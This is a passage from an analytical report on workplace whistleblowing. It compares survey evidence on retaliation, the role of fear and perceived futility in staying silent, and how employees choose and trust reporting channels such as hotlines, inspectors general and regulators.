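| Suspension | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| Dismissal | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Shunning, harassment and poor appraisals were the most common forms of retaliation in both years. The overall rate of reprisals and threats stayed the same, but people who suffered retaliation reported an average of about 4.6 of the forms on the questionnaire in 2010, up from 3.0 in 1992, and nearly all the forms became more common. With only 400 people, each percentage could be off by about 5 points, but the increases for promotion, training and demotion are well beyond that.

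The law at the time covered only some of these forms of retaliation. It prohibited agencies from using personnel actions, such as demotions, transfers and decisions about pay, to punish a protected disclosure. Being shunned by colleagues, the most common form of retaliation, was not a personnel action, so whistleblowers had no remedy for it under that law.

Surveys also record what people believe about other people's motives. The MSPB suggests that some managers may have had legitimate reasons for a decision but explained them badly, leading the employee to blame her report. Conversely, an employee whose manager quietly removes her name from a promotion list may never find out that her report was the reason, and she would say in a survey that nothing had happened.

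### Why the business surveys give higher rates

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an association for people who run corporate ethics programs, conducts the Global Business Ethics Survey. The share of American reporters at for-profit companies who said they experienced retaliation rose from 22% in 2013 to 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020, according to ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021).

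Part of the last jump probably comes from a change in the questionnaire. In 2017 people could answer only yes or no. In 2020 they could answer "yes, after every report", "yes, after some of the reports" or "no, I never experienced retaliation", and ECI counted either yes as retaliation. Someone who had reported five problems and been treated coldly once might have answered no in 2017 but "after some of the reports" in 2020. The new wording cannot explain the earlier doubling, from 22% to 44%, which happened before the change.

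The pandemic may also have raised the 2020 figure. At American companies that had gone through at least one organizational change, such as a merger or new top management, 86% of reporters said they had experienced retaliation, compared with 54% at companies with no such change. Managers under strain may retaliate more. But organizational changes also bring unwelcome reassignments and new supervisors to people who reported nothing, so a reporter may mistake one of these for punishment.

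In ECI's 2020 figures, 92% of American top managers who reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, compared with 45% of reporters outside management. This is surprising, because one would expect senior people to be harder to punish. But the 92% may overstate how dangerous each report is, because the survey counted anyone who experienced retaliation at least once, and many top managers had probably made more reports. They were nearly twice as likely to have observed misconduct (62%, compared with 34%). If each report carried an independent 20% risk of retaliation, a person who made one report would have a 20% chance of experiencing it, and a person who made five would have a 67% chance.

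The forms of retaliation in the business survey partly match the federal ones. Of the Americans who answered, 24% said other employees had ignored them or treated them differently, 22% described verbal abuse by a manager and 19% a poor performance review. But 19% also said someone had damaged their property, and 19% said someone had stolen from them. Vandalism seems unlikely to be as common a response to a report as a bad review, so some people may have ticked these answers carelessly.

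The 2023 edition gives a lower rate. According to Jaeger's summary for compliance officers, ECI surveyed more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries, and 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. Jaeger also gives 46% for 2020, but ECI's earlier report put the median across ten countries at 61% that year. ECI probably calculated the two 2020 figures over different groups of countries, so comparing the 61% for 2020 with the 46% for 2023 would wrongly suggest a large improvement.

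The consulting firm EY asked more broadly whether people had faced retaliation themselves or had witnessed adverse consequences for someone else who reported misconduct. Four in ten board members said yes, compared with 16% of employees. Several people can witness the same case, so neither figure measures how many reporters are punished.

The federal data are the best of these for an employee judging her own risk, because they separate identified reporters from unidentified ones and actual reprisals from threats. However, federal employees have more job security than most workers. The business surveys suggest that the risk may be higher in companies, but changes in wording and coverage make it hard to tell how much higher.

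### The people who left

In *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell studied the people whom workplace surveys miss. They surveyed 92 whistleblowers in 2018 and interviewed 58. Every participant had been dismissed, had resigned or had moved within the organization because of a disclosure.

Of the 92, 63% said their employer had dismissed them, 28% said they had resigned, and 62% said they had been demoted or given a more menial role (some reported more than one of these). Of the 77 who answered a question about blacklisting, about 71% said their industry had blacklisted them in some way. Of the 60 who gave their earnings before and after the disclosure, 40 were earning less and 11 were earning more. Those who became unemployed were out of work for an average of three and a half years. About two-thirds of all respondents said their physical and mental health had worsened.

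The researchers estimated the average total cost, including lost income, legal fees and health care, at £216,987 per person. A few very large losses pull this average up. Only 42% lost more than £100,000, so a typical respondent lost less than half the average.

These findings show how bad things can get when a report goes wrong. They can't show how often whistleblowers lose their jobs, because the researchers recruited only people who had lost their role after a disclosure. Kenny and colleagues found most respondents through advocacy groups and personal contacts, and they argue that their figures may understate the costs because these people had better support than most whistleblowers. But people with ruinous costs may also be more likely to contact an advocacy group, which would make the figures overstate the costs.

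Studies based on court records have a similar selection problem. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos's *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* followed the careers of up to 1,168 people who had filed lawsuits accusing companies of defrauding the government. A clerk whose manager thanks her and corrects an invoice never appears in such records. Famous cases are an even more selective sample, because journalists have little reason to cover a problem that was quietly corrected.

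### Who gets punished

In *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, Rehg, Miceli and colleagues (2008) surveyed military and civilian employees at a large American base to find which conditions make retaliation more likely. They used structural equation modeling, which estimates several linked relationships at once.

They treated whistleblowing as an attempt to influence the organization, so they expected the outcome to depend on power. An engineer who is hard to replace has much more protection than a new administrative assistant, because driving the engineer out would do the organization more harm. Support from others should also help, because a manager who punishes someone with many allies may have to deal with all of them.

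Women were more likely than men to say they had suffered retaliation. For both, retaliation was associated with a lack of support from others. It was also associated with having little power among men, and with serious wrongdoing and wrongdoing that affected the whistleblower directly among women. Power was not a significant predictor for women. Rank may protect men better than it protects women, but the survey data can't establish the reason for the difference.

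If the result for women holds more widely, reports of serious wrongdoing, including those about large hazards, are among the riskiest to make, even though they matter most to the public. A manager has more to gain from retaliating when a report could lead to prosecution or the loss of a major contract than when it would only cause embarrassment over minor waste.

Everyone in the study worked at a single base, and the researchers measured retaliation as the whistleblowers perceived it. Lack of support may also partly result from retaliation, because a woman whose colleagues shun her after a report will truthfully say that they didn't support her. The Merit Systems Protection Board found no sign that gender, age or salary affected the treatment that identified reporters described, though it warned that its numbers were too small for reliable comparisons.

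*Whistle-blowers face retaliation* describes evidence from the auditors' survey that people who report anonymously, and whom management later identifies, may be more likely to suffer retaliation than people who complain openly. This may be because managers see concealment as a sign of bad faith. People may also choose anonymity when they already expect a hostile response, in which case the hostility would explain both the anonymity and the retaliation.

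Retaliation does not always stop a whistleblower. Rehg and colleagues found that women who had suffered it were more likely to report again through external channels, but found no such relationship for men. In 2010, 26% of the federal employees who described a reprisal or a threat took no action about it, down from 45% in 1992. An employer who punishes an internal complaint may therefore turn it into an external one, though the punishment may also discourage colleagues who see it from reporting.

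### What people say about fear

Surveys give conflicting impressions of how much fear matters. According to the law firm Outten & Golden, 59% of the people in a 2025 survey who would not report misconduct cited fear of retaliation. That percentage excludes everyone who was willing to report, so if 20% of a workforce were unwilling, those citing fear would make up about 12% of all employees.

In 2010 the MSPB asked everyone in its sample what would affect their decision to report wrongdoing if they observed it the next day. Concern about having enough proof would matter to some or a great extent for 74%, and concern about suspension, demotion or dismissal would for 37%. The MSPB concluded that fear of personal consequences often isn't the most important consideration. However, 80% also said it would be important to be able to report without disclosing their identity, which suggests that many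 thought reporting could bring them trouble.

Inspectors general, who receive such reports, were also cautious. The MSPB asked their offices what they would tell someone they cared about who was thinking of making a disclosure. Many said they would encourage it, but most added a warning about possible consequences, especially retaliation.

Reporting and retaliation can rise together within a country. Among Americans who observed misconduct, the share who told ECI that they had reported it rose from 69% in 2017 to 86% in 2020, while the retaliation rate among reporters rose from 44% to 79%. Reporting should have fallen if fear of retaliation were the main reason people stayed silent, but ECI changed the answer options for both questions in 2020, and retaliation can also rise because people are reporting more contentious things.

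These answers don't show what people would have done if they had less to fear. Dungan and colleagues found that fear of reprisal did not distinguish federal employees who had reported real wrongdoing from those who had told nobody. The employees answered the questions after choosing whether to report, so this result also can't show what they would have done if retaliation had been more or less severe.

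### A natural experiment with unemployment benefits

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied a situation in which the financial cost of being fired changed. Unemployment insurance in the United States replaces part of a worker's wages for a limited time after she loses her job, and each state sets its own benefit levels. When a state raises its benefits, dismissal becomes less costly for all workers there, including those fired for complaining.

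Suppose a warehouse worker earns $800 a week and would need 20 weeks to find another job. If she were dismissed, she would lose $9,000 in income with a weekly unemployment benefit of $350, but $8,000 with a benefit of $400. The higher benefit reduces her loss without changing her courage or her supervisor's behavior. If fear of losing a job keeps people silent, complaints should rise after such increases.

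The researchers counted the safety complaints that employees at each workplace filed with the regulator and found that complaints rose with large increases in benefits. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that the additional complaints had merit and did not come mainly from employees with grudges.

The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, judging by their weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This suggests that higher benefits affected complaints by reducing fear of retaliation. If they had worked in another way, for example by making employees less anxious about money in general, the effect should have appeared in good and bad workplaces alike.

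Another version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9% if a law completely eliminated job losses for whistleblowers. This figure is extrapolated from state benefit increases that removed only part of the cost of losing a job, so the true effect of removing all of it could be larger or smaller. The same version also rules out the possibility that complaints rose because higher benefits led to more misconduct.

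The study counts only complaints, so it can't give a reporting rate. Those complaints are about safety and go to a regulator, and employees may weigh an internal report about fraud differently. Unemployment benefits also don't prevent shunning or a blocked promotion, so the estimate leaves out any silence caused by fear of those. Benefits are capped, so an increase matters much less to someone whose salary is many times the maximum payment.

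Two other studies use changes in the risk of speaking up. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) examines exceptions to at-will employment, the American rule that lets employers dismiss people for almost any reason. Injuries fell substantially after some states barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. Protection should make workers claim for more injuries, so a change in claiming is unlikely to explain the fall. The fall is consistent with employers fixing hazards when workers can complain safely. But the states protected compensation claims and whistleblowing together, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from whistleblowing.

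The other study concerns an increase in the risk of reporting. The Upjohn Institute's *Workers' Willingness to Exercise Their Right to Complain to OSHA* describes a project on two immigration enforcement programs that reached different parts of the United States at different times. The researchers set out to test whether injuries and complaints to the federal safety regulator changed at workplaces that employed Latino workers, some of whom might fear that a complaint would expose them or their relatives to deportation. The subtitle of the resulting 2021 working paper, "Deterring Worker Complaints Worsens Workplace Safety", gives its conclusion.

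### How fear can matter without predicting who reports

The natural experiment and the weak survey result may both be right, because they compared different things. The survey compared how more fearful and less fearful people had behaved, while the natural experiment compared the same kinds of workplace before and after dismissal became less costly.

Fear that nearly everyone shares can keep some people silent, even though it cannot explain why one person reports and another does not. If all 50 employees in an office believe that the director fires anyone who complains, 10 might still report him because they are close to retirement or particularly angry. A survey would find those 10 as afraid as the other 40, so fear would not correlate with reporting. But if the director lost his power to fire people, 20 might report him, which would mean that fear had been silencing 10 of them.

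The size of the effect also helps to reconcile the two. A 36.9% rise in complaints adds few reporters, because few people complain to outsiders to begin with. In the 2010 federal survey, 359 of 3,677 observers (9.8%) had used an external channel, and a 36.9% rise would bring that share to 13.4%. Some of the additional external reporters would already have reported internally, so the share who told nobody would fall by less than 3.6 percentage points. The federal analysis compared people who had made any kind of report with people who had told nobody, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size.

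The two studies also concern different punishments and different workers. Unemployment benefits make dismissal less harmful, whereas Dungan and colleagues' measure of fear mainly covered lesser harms, such as losing a promotion or an award. It excluded the survey's question about suspension, demotion or dismissal. Federal employees have stronger protection against dismissal than most private employees, so fear of it may have less influence on whether they report.

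The natural experiment is the better evidence on whether fear causes silence. It suggests that the risk of losing a job keeps some people from reporting, mostly in workplaces where retaliation is likely, but that many observers would stay silent even without that risk.

Telling employees that they are safe may not have the same effect as making them safer. Most of the largest American companies explicitly promise not to retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, but the American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which such promises had the opposite of their intended effect, possibly because they remind people of a danger they had not been thinking about. Employees also have to decide whether to believe their company's promise, whereas they can look up what unemployment benefits their state pays.

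## How much depends on whether people expect a report to change anything?

Many observers would probably stay silent even if nobody could punish them. Those who explain their silence mention futility more often than fear. In 1983 the MSPB asked federal employees why they had told nobody about wrongdoing they had seen. Across all the agencies surveyed, 61% doubted that anyone would correct the activity, and 34% said that reporting it was too great a risk. In the 14 agencies that the MSPB had also surveyed in 1980, the 1983 figures were 53% and 37%.

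People could give more than one reason, and fear of reprisal and doubt that a report would work reinforce each other. An employee might accept a small risk of a bad appraisal if she thought her report had an even chance of stopping a fraud. If she thinks the chance is one in fifty, the same risk may keep her quiet. A better chance of success could then change her mind even if halving the risk would not.

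Between 1980 and 1983, the share of silent observers who cited risk rose from 20% to 37%, while the share who cited futility stayed at 53%. The share of observers who told nobody barely changed, from 70% to 69%. This could mean that fear had little to do with who reported, but only 324 silent observers answered in 1983, and they had probably seen different things from those in 1980. In 1980, 12% of silent observers said the matter was not important enough to report, compared with 1% in 1983. If the 1983 cases were more serious, that could have led some observers to report and made others too afraid to, leaving the overall rate of silence unchanged.

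In 1983, only 13% of employees who observed wrongdoing but didn't report it thought that nothing could be done about it. Most of those who expected a report to change nothing therefore seem to have doubted their agency's willingness to act rather than its ability.

### What employees say would encourage them

In 2010 the MSPB asked its whole sample how important various considerations would be in encouraging them to report an illegal or wasteful activity.

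| Consideration | Very important | Very or somewhat important |
|---|---|---|
| The activity might endanger lives | 91% | 97% |
| It would cost the government a serious amount | 60% | 92% |
| Someone would correct it | 57% | 90% |
| It was a serious ethical violation, though the cost was small | 49% | 82% |
| The recipients would keep the reporter's identity confidential | 53% | 80% |
| The wrongdoers would face punishment | 38% | 71% |
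| The reporter would have protection from reprisal | 59% | 62% (probably an error) |
| Management would recognize the reporter's good deed | 17% | 34% |
| The reporter could receive a cash award | 7% | 16% |

The MSPB concluded that employees care more about whether their agency will act on a report than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves, but the gap is probably much smaller than its published figures show. In those figures, 90% of employees considered it important that the problem would be corrected, and 62% considered it important that they would be protected from reprisal. The 62% is probably wrong, because the answers about protection add up to only 77%, while those for every other consideration add up to about 100%. The report gives 2.5% for "somewhat important", where about 25.6% would complete the row. The equivalent figure in 1992 was 23.8%. If 25.6% is right, about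 85% of employees would have considered protection important, five points fewer than for correction. Slightly more employees called protection "very important" than called correction "very important".

An earlier survey by another agency also found a small gap. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed 1,055 federal employees for *Whistleblower Protection* (1992). It found that 90% considered action on the problem to be of great or very great importance in encouraging them to report misconduct. The figures were 88% for the problem's seriousness, 84% for protection from reprisal and 68% for anonymity.

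The MSPB also asked about concerns that might affect a decision to report. 54% of respondents said the belief that nobody would stop the wrongdoing would matter to some or a great extent, and 41% said the same of the belief that nobody could stop it. Fewer said so of any single form of punishment, with the highest figure being 39%, for retaliation of a kind not listed.

But the list split fear of management's reaction across eight questions, on topics such as appraisals, promotions, awards and training. An employee who worried only about her appraisal would count toward only one of these percentages. The share with at least one such worry is at least 39% and could be above 54%. The federal surveys therefore show that employees care a lot about whether a report will work, but not that they care about this much more than about their own safety.

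### Do the reasons people give explain what they do?

The 1983 question went only to people who had stayed silent. If 53% of those who reported had also expected nothing to happen, this expectation could not explain why one group reported and the other didn't. A fair test would compare the expectations of both groups, preferably recorded before people decided whether to report.

Employees who stayed silent may also find it easier to say that the agency would have done nothing than to admit they were afraid. Some may have decided only later that reporting was useless, after watching the wrongdoing continue for months. The 2010 answers have a different weakness, because 89% of that sample had seen no wrongdoing in the past year and were predicting their own behavior. People may also understate motives they consider unworthy, which makes the 16% figure for a cash award particularly doubtful.

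Evidence from real cases is scarcer. Dungan and colleagues' analysis can't show how much this expectation matters, because it left out whether people expected a report to work. The closest result comes from Miceli and colleagues, who found in 2012 that people who thought they had more leverage were more likely to have reported. Leverage is similar to perceived efficacy, but people whose reports had succeeded might remember having had more leverage than they felt they had at the time.

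Studies of intentions to report have similar results. Nicholls and colleagues found that all six studies of perceived behavioral control linked it to stronger intentions to report, and that people who felt hopeless were less willing to report. But being able to make a report differs from being able to change anything by making it, and a bookkeeper who is sure she can fill in a hotline form may be just as sure that nobody will read it.

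### Safe to speak, or worth speaking

Research on employee voice, which means speaking up at work with ideas or concerns, distinguishes psychological safety, the belief that speaking up will not bring harm, from perceived impact, the belief that it will change something. Whistleblowing surveys tend to mix the two. An employee can hold either belief without the other. For example, a junior analyst with a kind but powerless manager may feel safe raising a problem but see no point in doing so.

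A meta-analysis by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, found that perceived impact was more strongly related to how much people spoke up, and psychological safety to how much they held back. According to Psych Safety's practitioner summary of the same title, the analysis covered 162 papers. Perceived impact accounted for 67% of the explained variation in speaking up, and psychological safety for 28%. For holding back, psychological safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%. These are shares of the variation that the researchers could explain, not of all differences between people.

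Speaking up and staying silent have different predictors, which is possible because the same person can do both often over time. Imagine an engineer who notices 20 problems in a year, raises 10 and keeps 10 to herself, and a colleague who notices 4, raises 2 and keeps 2 to himself. The engineer speaks up more than her colleague and also holds back more. Sherf and colleagues found an average correlation of only −0.15 between voice and silence.

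The researchers explain the difference by distinguishing two systems of motivation, one that moves people toward what they want and one that moves them away from threats. On this view, people speak up to get a result, so their decision depends on how likely a result seems, while people who hold back do so to avoid harm and are influenced more by how dangerous speaking seems. Psych Safety adds that the researchers found the same pattern for warnings about problems. Such warnings are meant to prevent harm, but the person giving one is still taking a risk to achieve something.

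Sherf and colleagues repeated the study with a panel of employees over six months. Employees' beliefs predicted their later voice and silence, but not the reverse. This helps with the timing problem in the federal surveys but doesn't prove that beliefs caused the behavior, because a new manager could change both.

The results seem to conflict with the 1983 survey, in which silent observers cited futility more often than fear. Part of the conflict comes from the word "silence", which in voice research means how much a person deliberately withholds across many issues. The MSPB counted people who had not reported one particular case, and for a single issue voice and silence are opposites. A federal employee who never reported a wasteful contract because she saw no point may be closer to what Sherf and colleagues would call low voice. Their findings are therefore compatible with the idea that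 perceived impact matters for reporting, but most voice research concerns ordinary suggestions and problems, not accusations against a colleague or manager.

*When is silence golden*, a separate meta-analysis, also found that psychological safety explained much of the variation in silence, while factors such as autonomy explained much of the variation in voice. The associations differed between forms of silence, so a single average for silence may hide these differences.

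A Korean survey about patient safety fits the pattern less well. In *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version of the speaking up about patient safety questionnaire*, withholding concerns correlated more strongly with a climate of resignation about speaking up (0.45) than with psychological safety (−0.31). Resignation had no clear relation to speaking up (0.05). If resignation mostly means thinking that speaking is pointless, this is nearly the reverse of what Sherf and colleagues would predict. One survey doesn't outweigh a large meta-analysis, but it suggests that a sense of futility can also make people withhold concerns, at least about dangers to patients.

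### Speaking up about hazards

Researchers use the term "safety voice" for speaking up about hazards at work to prevent accidents. Most of it is more routine than whistleblowing. A warehouse worker who points out a loose shelf is using safety voice, but is reporting wrongdoing only if she believes someone is breaking a rule or knowingly leaving people in danger.

*See something, say something*, by Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, combined 49 studies with 50,856 participants. Workers spoke up more about safety where the work environment, leaders and workers at all levels supported it. Those who spoke up more also complied more with safety rules, and speaking up helped to explain compliance even after the researchers accounted for safety knowledge and motivation. In a single study, *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice*, safety climate (workers' shared sense of how seriously their employer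 takes safety) predicted both speaking up about safety (coefficient 0.46) and psychological safety (0.39).

These results can't show which of the two beliefs matters more, because a supportive workplace strengthens both. A supervisor who repairs a machine guard an hour after someone complains about it shows the whole team that complaints are welcome and that they work. The federal surveys suggest that people care most about speaking up when lives are at stake, since 97% said this would encourage them to report. But very few observers in those surveys had seen a danger to health or safety, so it is less certain how many people report one when they see it.

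### What Norway adds

Norwegian employees have more formal influence over how their employers respond to problems than most American employees do. Engelstad and Trygstad (2024), in *Whistleblowing*, describe three institutions in place since the 1960s and 1970s: national collective bargaining, employee representatives on company boards, and employee participation in workplace health and safety. In 2007 Norway added whistleblower protection to its Working Environment Act.

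Skivenes and Trygstad studied whether such arrangements matter in *Explaining whistle blowing processes in the Norwegian labour market* (2015). They used survey answers from 6,000 employees to examine who reported wrongdoing, how effective the reports were and how others reacted. Institutional factors and the power that came with employees' positions in the organization mattered, while their individual sources of power had little impact.

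One explanation is that institutions can give influence to people who have little of their own. A cleaner who notices a blocked fire exit may be unable to make a manager listen, but she could tell a colleague who has a formal role in safety. The success of her report would then depend less on her standing and more on his. This would also explain the contrast with the American base that Rehg and colleagues studied, where men with little power were more likely to suffer retaliation.

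The Norwegian survey can't establish this explanation by itself, because workplaces with good procedures may also have better managers, and Norway differs from the United States in many ways besides its labor institutions. It is also unclear whether reporting is much safer in Norway. Fafo's *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018*, from a Norwegian research institute, reports that 12% to 25% of whistleblowers experience sanctions, depending on the Norwegian study. That is close to the estimate for American federal reporters in 2010, although the studies may not count the same things as punishment.

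Fafo argues that managers usually have good reasons to correct wrongdoing, because it can damage the organization's finances, working environment and reputation. But when the boss is responsible for the problem, reporting is riskier and the boss is less likely to correct it. In a 2010 MSPB survey, 79% of federal employees said they would be very or somewhat likely to report wrongdoing by a contractor, while 62% said the same about their own supervisor. Lower expectations of success and greater fear could each explain the difference.

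### How people learn whether reports work

Most employees have little experience of reporting wrongdoing, so they have to judge by what happened to other people. The MSPB says that they draw conclusions from how managers treat their colleagues. If a manager dismisses one person's concern, others may decide not to raise theirs. *The Bridge*, a review from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), cites research in which hostile supervisors weakened the climate for speaking up and people spoke up less afterwards. Official encouragement may not be enough to counter such experiences. In 2010, 63% of federal employees agreed that their agency actively encouraged them to report wrongdoing, but only 22% thought they would be praised at work for it.

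Employees also get a poor picture of how often reports work, because some corrections are kept private. Suppose ten people in a department make reports in a year and managers correct the problem in six cases, four of them through a private reprimand or a confidential settlement. Colleagues who know about all ten reports will see only two corrections, so they will put the success rate at 20% when it is really 60%. A person whose report led to a private correction may also think it led to nothing.

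This could be one reason why employees and inspectors general have such different impressions. When the MSPB asked the inspectors how useful employees' disclosures were, many of the 24 offices that replied said disclosures had led to successful prosecutions and savings. Both impressions may be accurate. Only 5% of observers in 2010 had told their agency's inspector general, compared with 33% who had told their immediate supervisor, so we can learn little from the inspectors' successes about what supervisors did.

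The MSPB recommends that managers report back to an employee who raises a concern. If they find no wrongdoing, they should explain why, and tell her that they took her concern seriously and that she was right to raise it. If they find wrongdoing, they should tell her what they did about it. Privacy law or a criminal case may prevent them from giving details, but they can often still say that they acted. The MSPB has not tested whether following this advice increases reporting. The best support for it is indirect and comes from Sherf and colleagues' panel, in which people who believed they had an impact spoke up more later.

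Telling only the person who reported what happened doesn't inform colleagues who are deciding whether to report something else. The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) urges agencies to praise whistleblowers publicly, but most respondents to its survey wanted their identity kept confidential. An organization could instead publish how many reports it received and how many led to a correction. In a large organization, these counts wouldn't identify anyone, but employees would have to trust them. In an office of 12 people, even a vague description of a case might reveal who reported it.

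Telling employees what happens to reports makes them more likely to expect change only if managers act on those reports. If managers ignored nine reports out of ten, publishing that figure would discourage the next person who saw wrongdoing. It would also confirm that employees who had stayed silent because they expected nothing to happen were right.

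## What makes employees trust a reporting channel, and when do they go outside?

An employee who has decided to report wrongdoing still has to choose whom to tell. Her options may include her supervisor, a hotline, an internal auditor or an outside regulator, and she may trust some far more than others. Her trust could depend on whether the channel protects her identity, whether the person she accuses has any control over it, and whether anyone tells her what came of her report. Most of the evidence compares people or firms that already differ in many ways, so it can rarely show what would happen if an employer changed only one of these features.

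### Knowing that a channel exists

Formal channels for internal reports are now common. The European Union requires organizations with 50 or more staff to have one, according to U4, an anti-corruption research center. The *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* from NAVEX, a company that sells hotline software, covers 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organizations. Those organizations employ about 77 million people, so there were about three reports for every 100 employees.

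Some reporting channels are hard or impossible to use. Soltes, in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested corporate hotlines by sending them requests for guidance. At 20% of the firms he found at least one obstacle on the phone, web or email line, and in many instances the channel did not work at all. An article from NAVEX Global (2018) describes leadership teams whose stated goal was to receive no reports, which a firm can easily achieve by not telling employees about its hotline.

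In 2010 about a third of federal employees told the MSPB that not knowing whom to tell would affect their decision to report, either to some extent or to a great extent. Rank may also affect which channels people consider. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, studied 868 people who had raised a concern at work and called Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises whistleblowers. None of the 113 unskilled workers had gone first to a specialist channel, such as a hotline or a compliance office, while 6% of the 125 managers had. The unskilled workers may not have known about these channels. The researchers also suggest that manual workers may see a company hotline as just another way of telling management.

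### Does training on rights work?

In the 2010 survey, 55% of federal employees agreed that their agency had taught them what their rights would be if they disclosed wrongdoing, and 24% disagreed. Of those who agreed, 74% thought the protections against reprisal were adequate, compared with 14% of those who disagreed.

A gap of 60 percentage points could appear even if training had no effect. An agency that takes whistleblowing seriously will probably both train its staff and keep its managers from retaliating, so its employees would have good reason to trust the protections even without the training. Answers can also depend on a person's general opinion of her employer. If two colleagues took the same course, the one who likes the agency may remember that the course taught her about her rights, while the one whose manager just passed her over for promotion may say that it taught her nothing.

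The figures also measure trust in the protections, not reporting. In 1992, 79% of federal employees said their agency had not informed them of their rights. So training seems to have spread widely by 2010, although the MSPB worded its question differently in the two years. Over the same period, the reporting rate among employees who observed wrongdoing barely changed, which fits Dungan and colleagues' finding that this training did not predict who reported.

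The MSPB thinks training may be one reason employees became more likely to file complaints about retaliation. Among those who described a reprisal or a threat, the share who complained to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates such cases, rose from 2% in 1992 to 9% in 2010. Accurate information can also help people keep their legal protection. Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, a study of the British rules, found that people often misunderstand what this protection means or how to qualify for it, and so risk losing it.

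An agency could test its training by giving it to randomly chosen offices a year before the rest and comparing how many observers in each group reported. It should also check whether the trained employees' beliefs were correct, because training that made people trust a weak law would raise the 74% figure and leave them in more danger.

### Confidential and anonymous reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and promises not to tell others, while the recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know who made it. Confidentiality therefore requires the reporter to trust the recipient. In 2010, the MSPB asked federal employees how far they trusted various recipients to keep a secret and to take an allegation seriously.

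| Recipient | Would keep my identity secret | Would take the allegation seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Agency inspector general | 70% | 79% |
| Office of Special Counsel | 71% | 77% |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | 71% | 81% |
| Government Accountability Office | 69% | 76% |
| Congress | 44% | 52% |
| News media | 23% | 55% |

Employees trusted journalists least to keep their identity secret, although some American journalists have gone to prison to protect a source. More than half of employees thought the media would take them seriously, so their doubts were mainly about being exposed. The MSPB warns that civil servants may have an unusually high opinion of other civil servants, and the survey took place when few Americans had confidence in Congress or the press.

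Anonymity removes the need to trust the recipient, but it is often hard to achieve. In 2011 the Office of Special Counsel generally did not consider anonymous disclosures and passed them to the agency's inspector general. Inspectors general accepted them, but one told the MSPB that wrongdoers could often work out from circumstantial evidence who had reported them. If only four people received an email about a faked inspection, a report that quotes it narrows the search to those four. Another inspector general's office suggested that anonymous reporters provide a list of people who might know more and include their own names. An investigator would then interview the reporter along with everyone else, so she would look like an ordinary witness.

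One office advised against anonymity for people who have already complained to management, or who have information that only a few people know. It recommended that they sign a form allowing the inspector general to reveal their names. To prove retaliation, an employee has to show that her manager knew about the report, and a manager who has officially been told her name cannot claim ignorance.

Many people who turn to a confidential channel have already lost much of its protection. In 66 of the British cases, the caller's last recorded report was to a specialist channel, but only 12 of those callers had gone there first. Most of the others had already told a line manager or someone higher up, who could easily guess who had prompted a later investigation. Vandekerckhove and Phillips advise people who run such channels to warn reporters of this and to assume that others know who the reporter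 is. Confidentiality therefore protects employees best if they use the channel before telling anyone else.

### Independence, feedback and the supervisor

A channel is independent if the person accused has no control over what happens to the report. In 72% of the British cases the wrongdoer ranked above the whistleblower, so a report up the normal chain of command could easily reach the wrongdoer or one of his friends. According to Vandekerckhove and Phillips, a 1998 study by Dworkin and Baucus examined 33 legal cases in which employees had lost their jobs for whistleblowing. Those who had reported internally had usually failed to stop the wrongdoing, partly because most had told managers who were involved in it.

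Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2015) found that firms that had lobbied against proposed whistleblower rules were less likely than other firms to let employees report to an independent party, such as the audit committee or an outside hotline, and more likely to send reports to management. The researchers argue that employees of the lobbying firms are better off going directly to a regulator when their accusation involves management.

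The British callers were more hopeful after telling someone independent. In the table, a good result means the caller said the wrongdoing had stopped or that she had high expectations of an investigation.

| First recipient | Callers with a known result | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 349 | 11% |
| Higher management | 153 | 20% |
| Specialist channel inside the organization | 21 | 38% |
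| Regulator | 19 | 53% |
| Other outside body, such as a professional association | 14 | 64% |

These figures exaggerate how often line managers failed. An employee whose manager fixed the problem had little reason to call an advice line, so the table leaves out most of the managers' successes. "Good" also mostly meant that callers were hopeful. None of the 19 callers who went first to a regulator said that the wrongdoing had stopped, and only two of the 14 who went first to another outside body did. Studies that did not recruit people through an advice line or a lawsuit give a different impression. Miceli and Near (2002) compared internal and external reports in three field studies of federal employees and North American auditors, and found no significant difference in effectiveness.

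Some callers may also have taken a solved problem to a regulator because they hadn't learned that their report had worked. Feedback could prevent such reports. Grant Thornton lists a lack of engagement with whistleblowers among the failings of the British system, along with poorly managed conflicts of interest. But neither study compared similar reporters who did and did not receive feedback, so the size of feedback's effect is unknown.

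Most employees tell their supervisor about wrongdoing before any compliance office hears of it, and usually before they think of themselves as whistleblowers. Of the 868 British callers, 52% had first told their line manager and 22% had first told someone higher up. Some went back to the same manager after getting no result, which suggests they thought the manager had overlooked the problem and would still act. A company that spends its whole budget on a hotline may neglect the supervisors who receive most reports first.

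### What does heavy use of a hotline mean?

When one company receives more hotline reports than another of the same size, the count alone doesn't show whether that company has more misconduct or employees who are more willing to report it. Suppose 100 wrongful acts take place at one company and its employees report 10, while 50 take place at another and its employees report 25. The second company has half the misconduct but two and a half times the reports.

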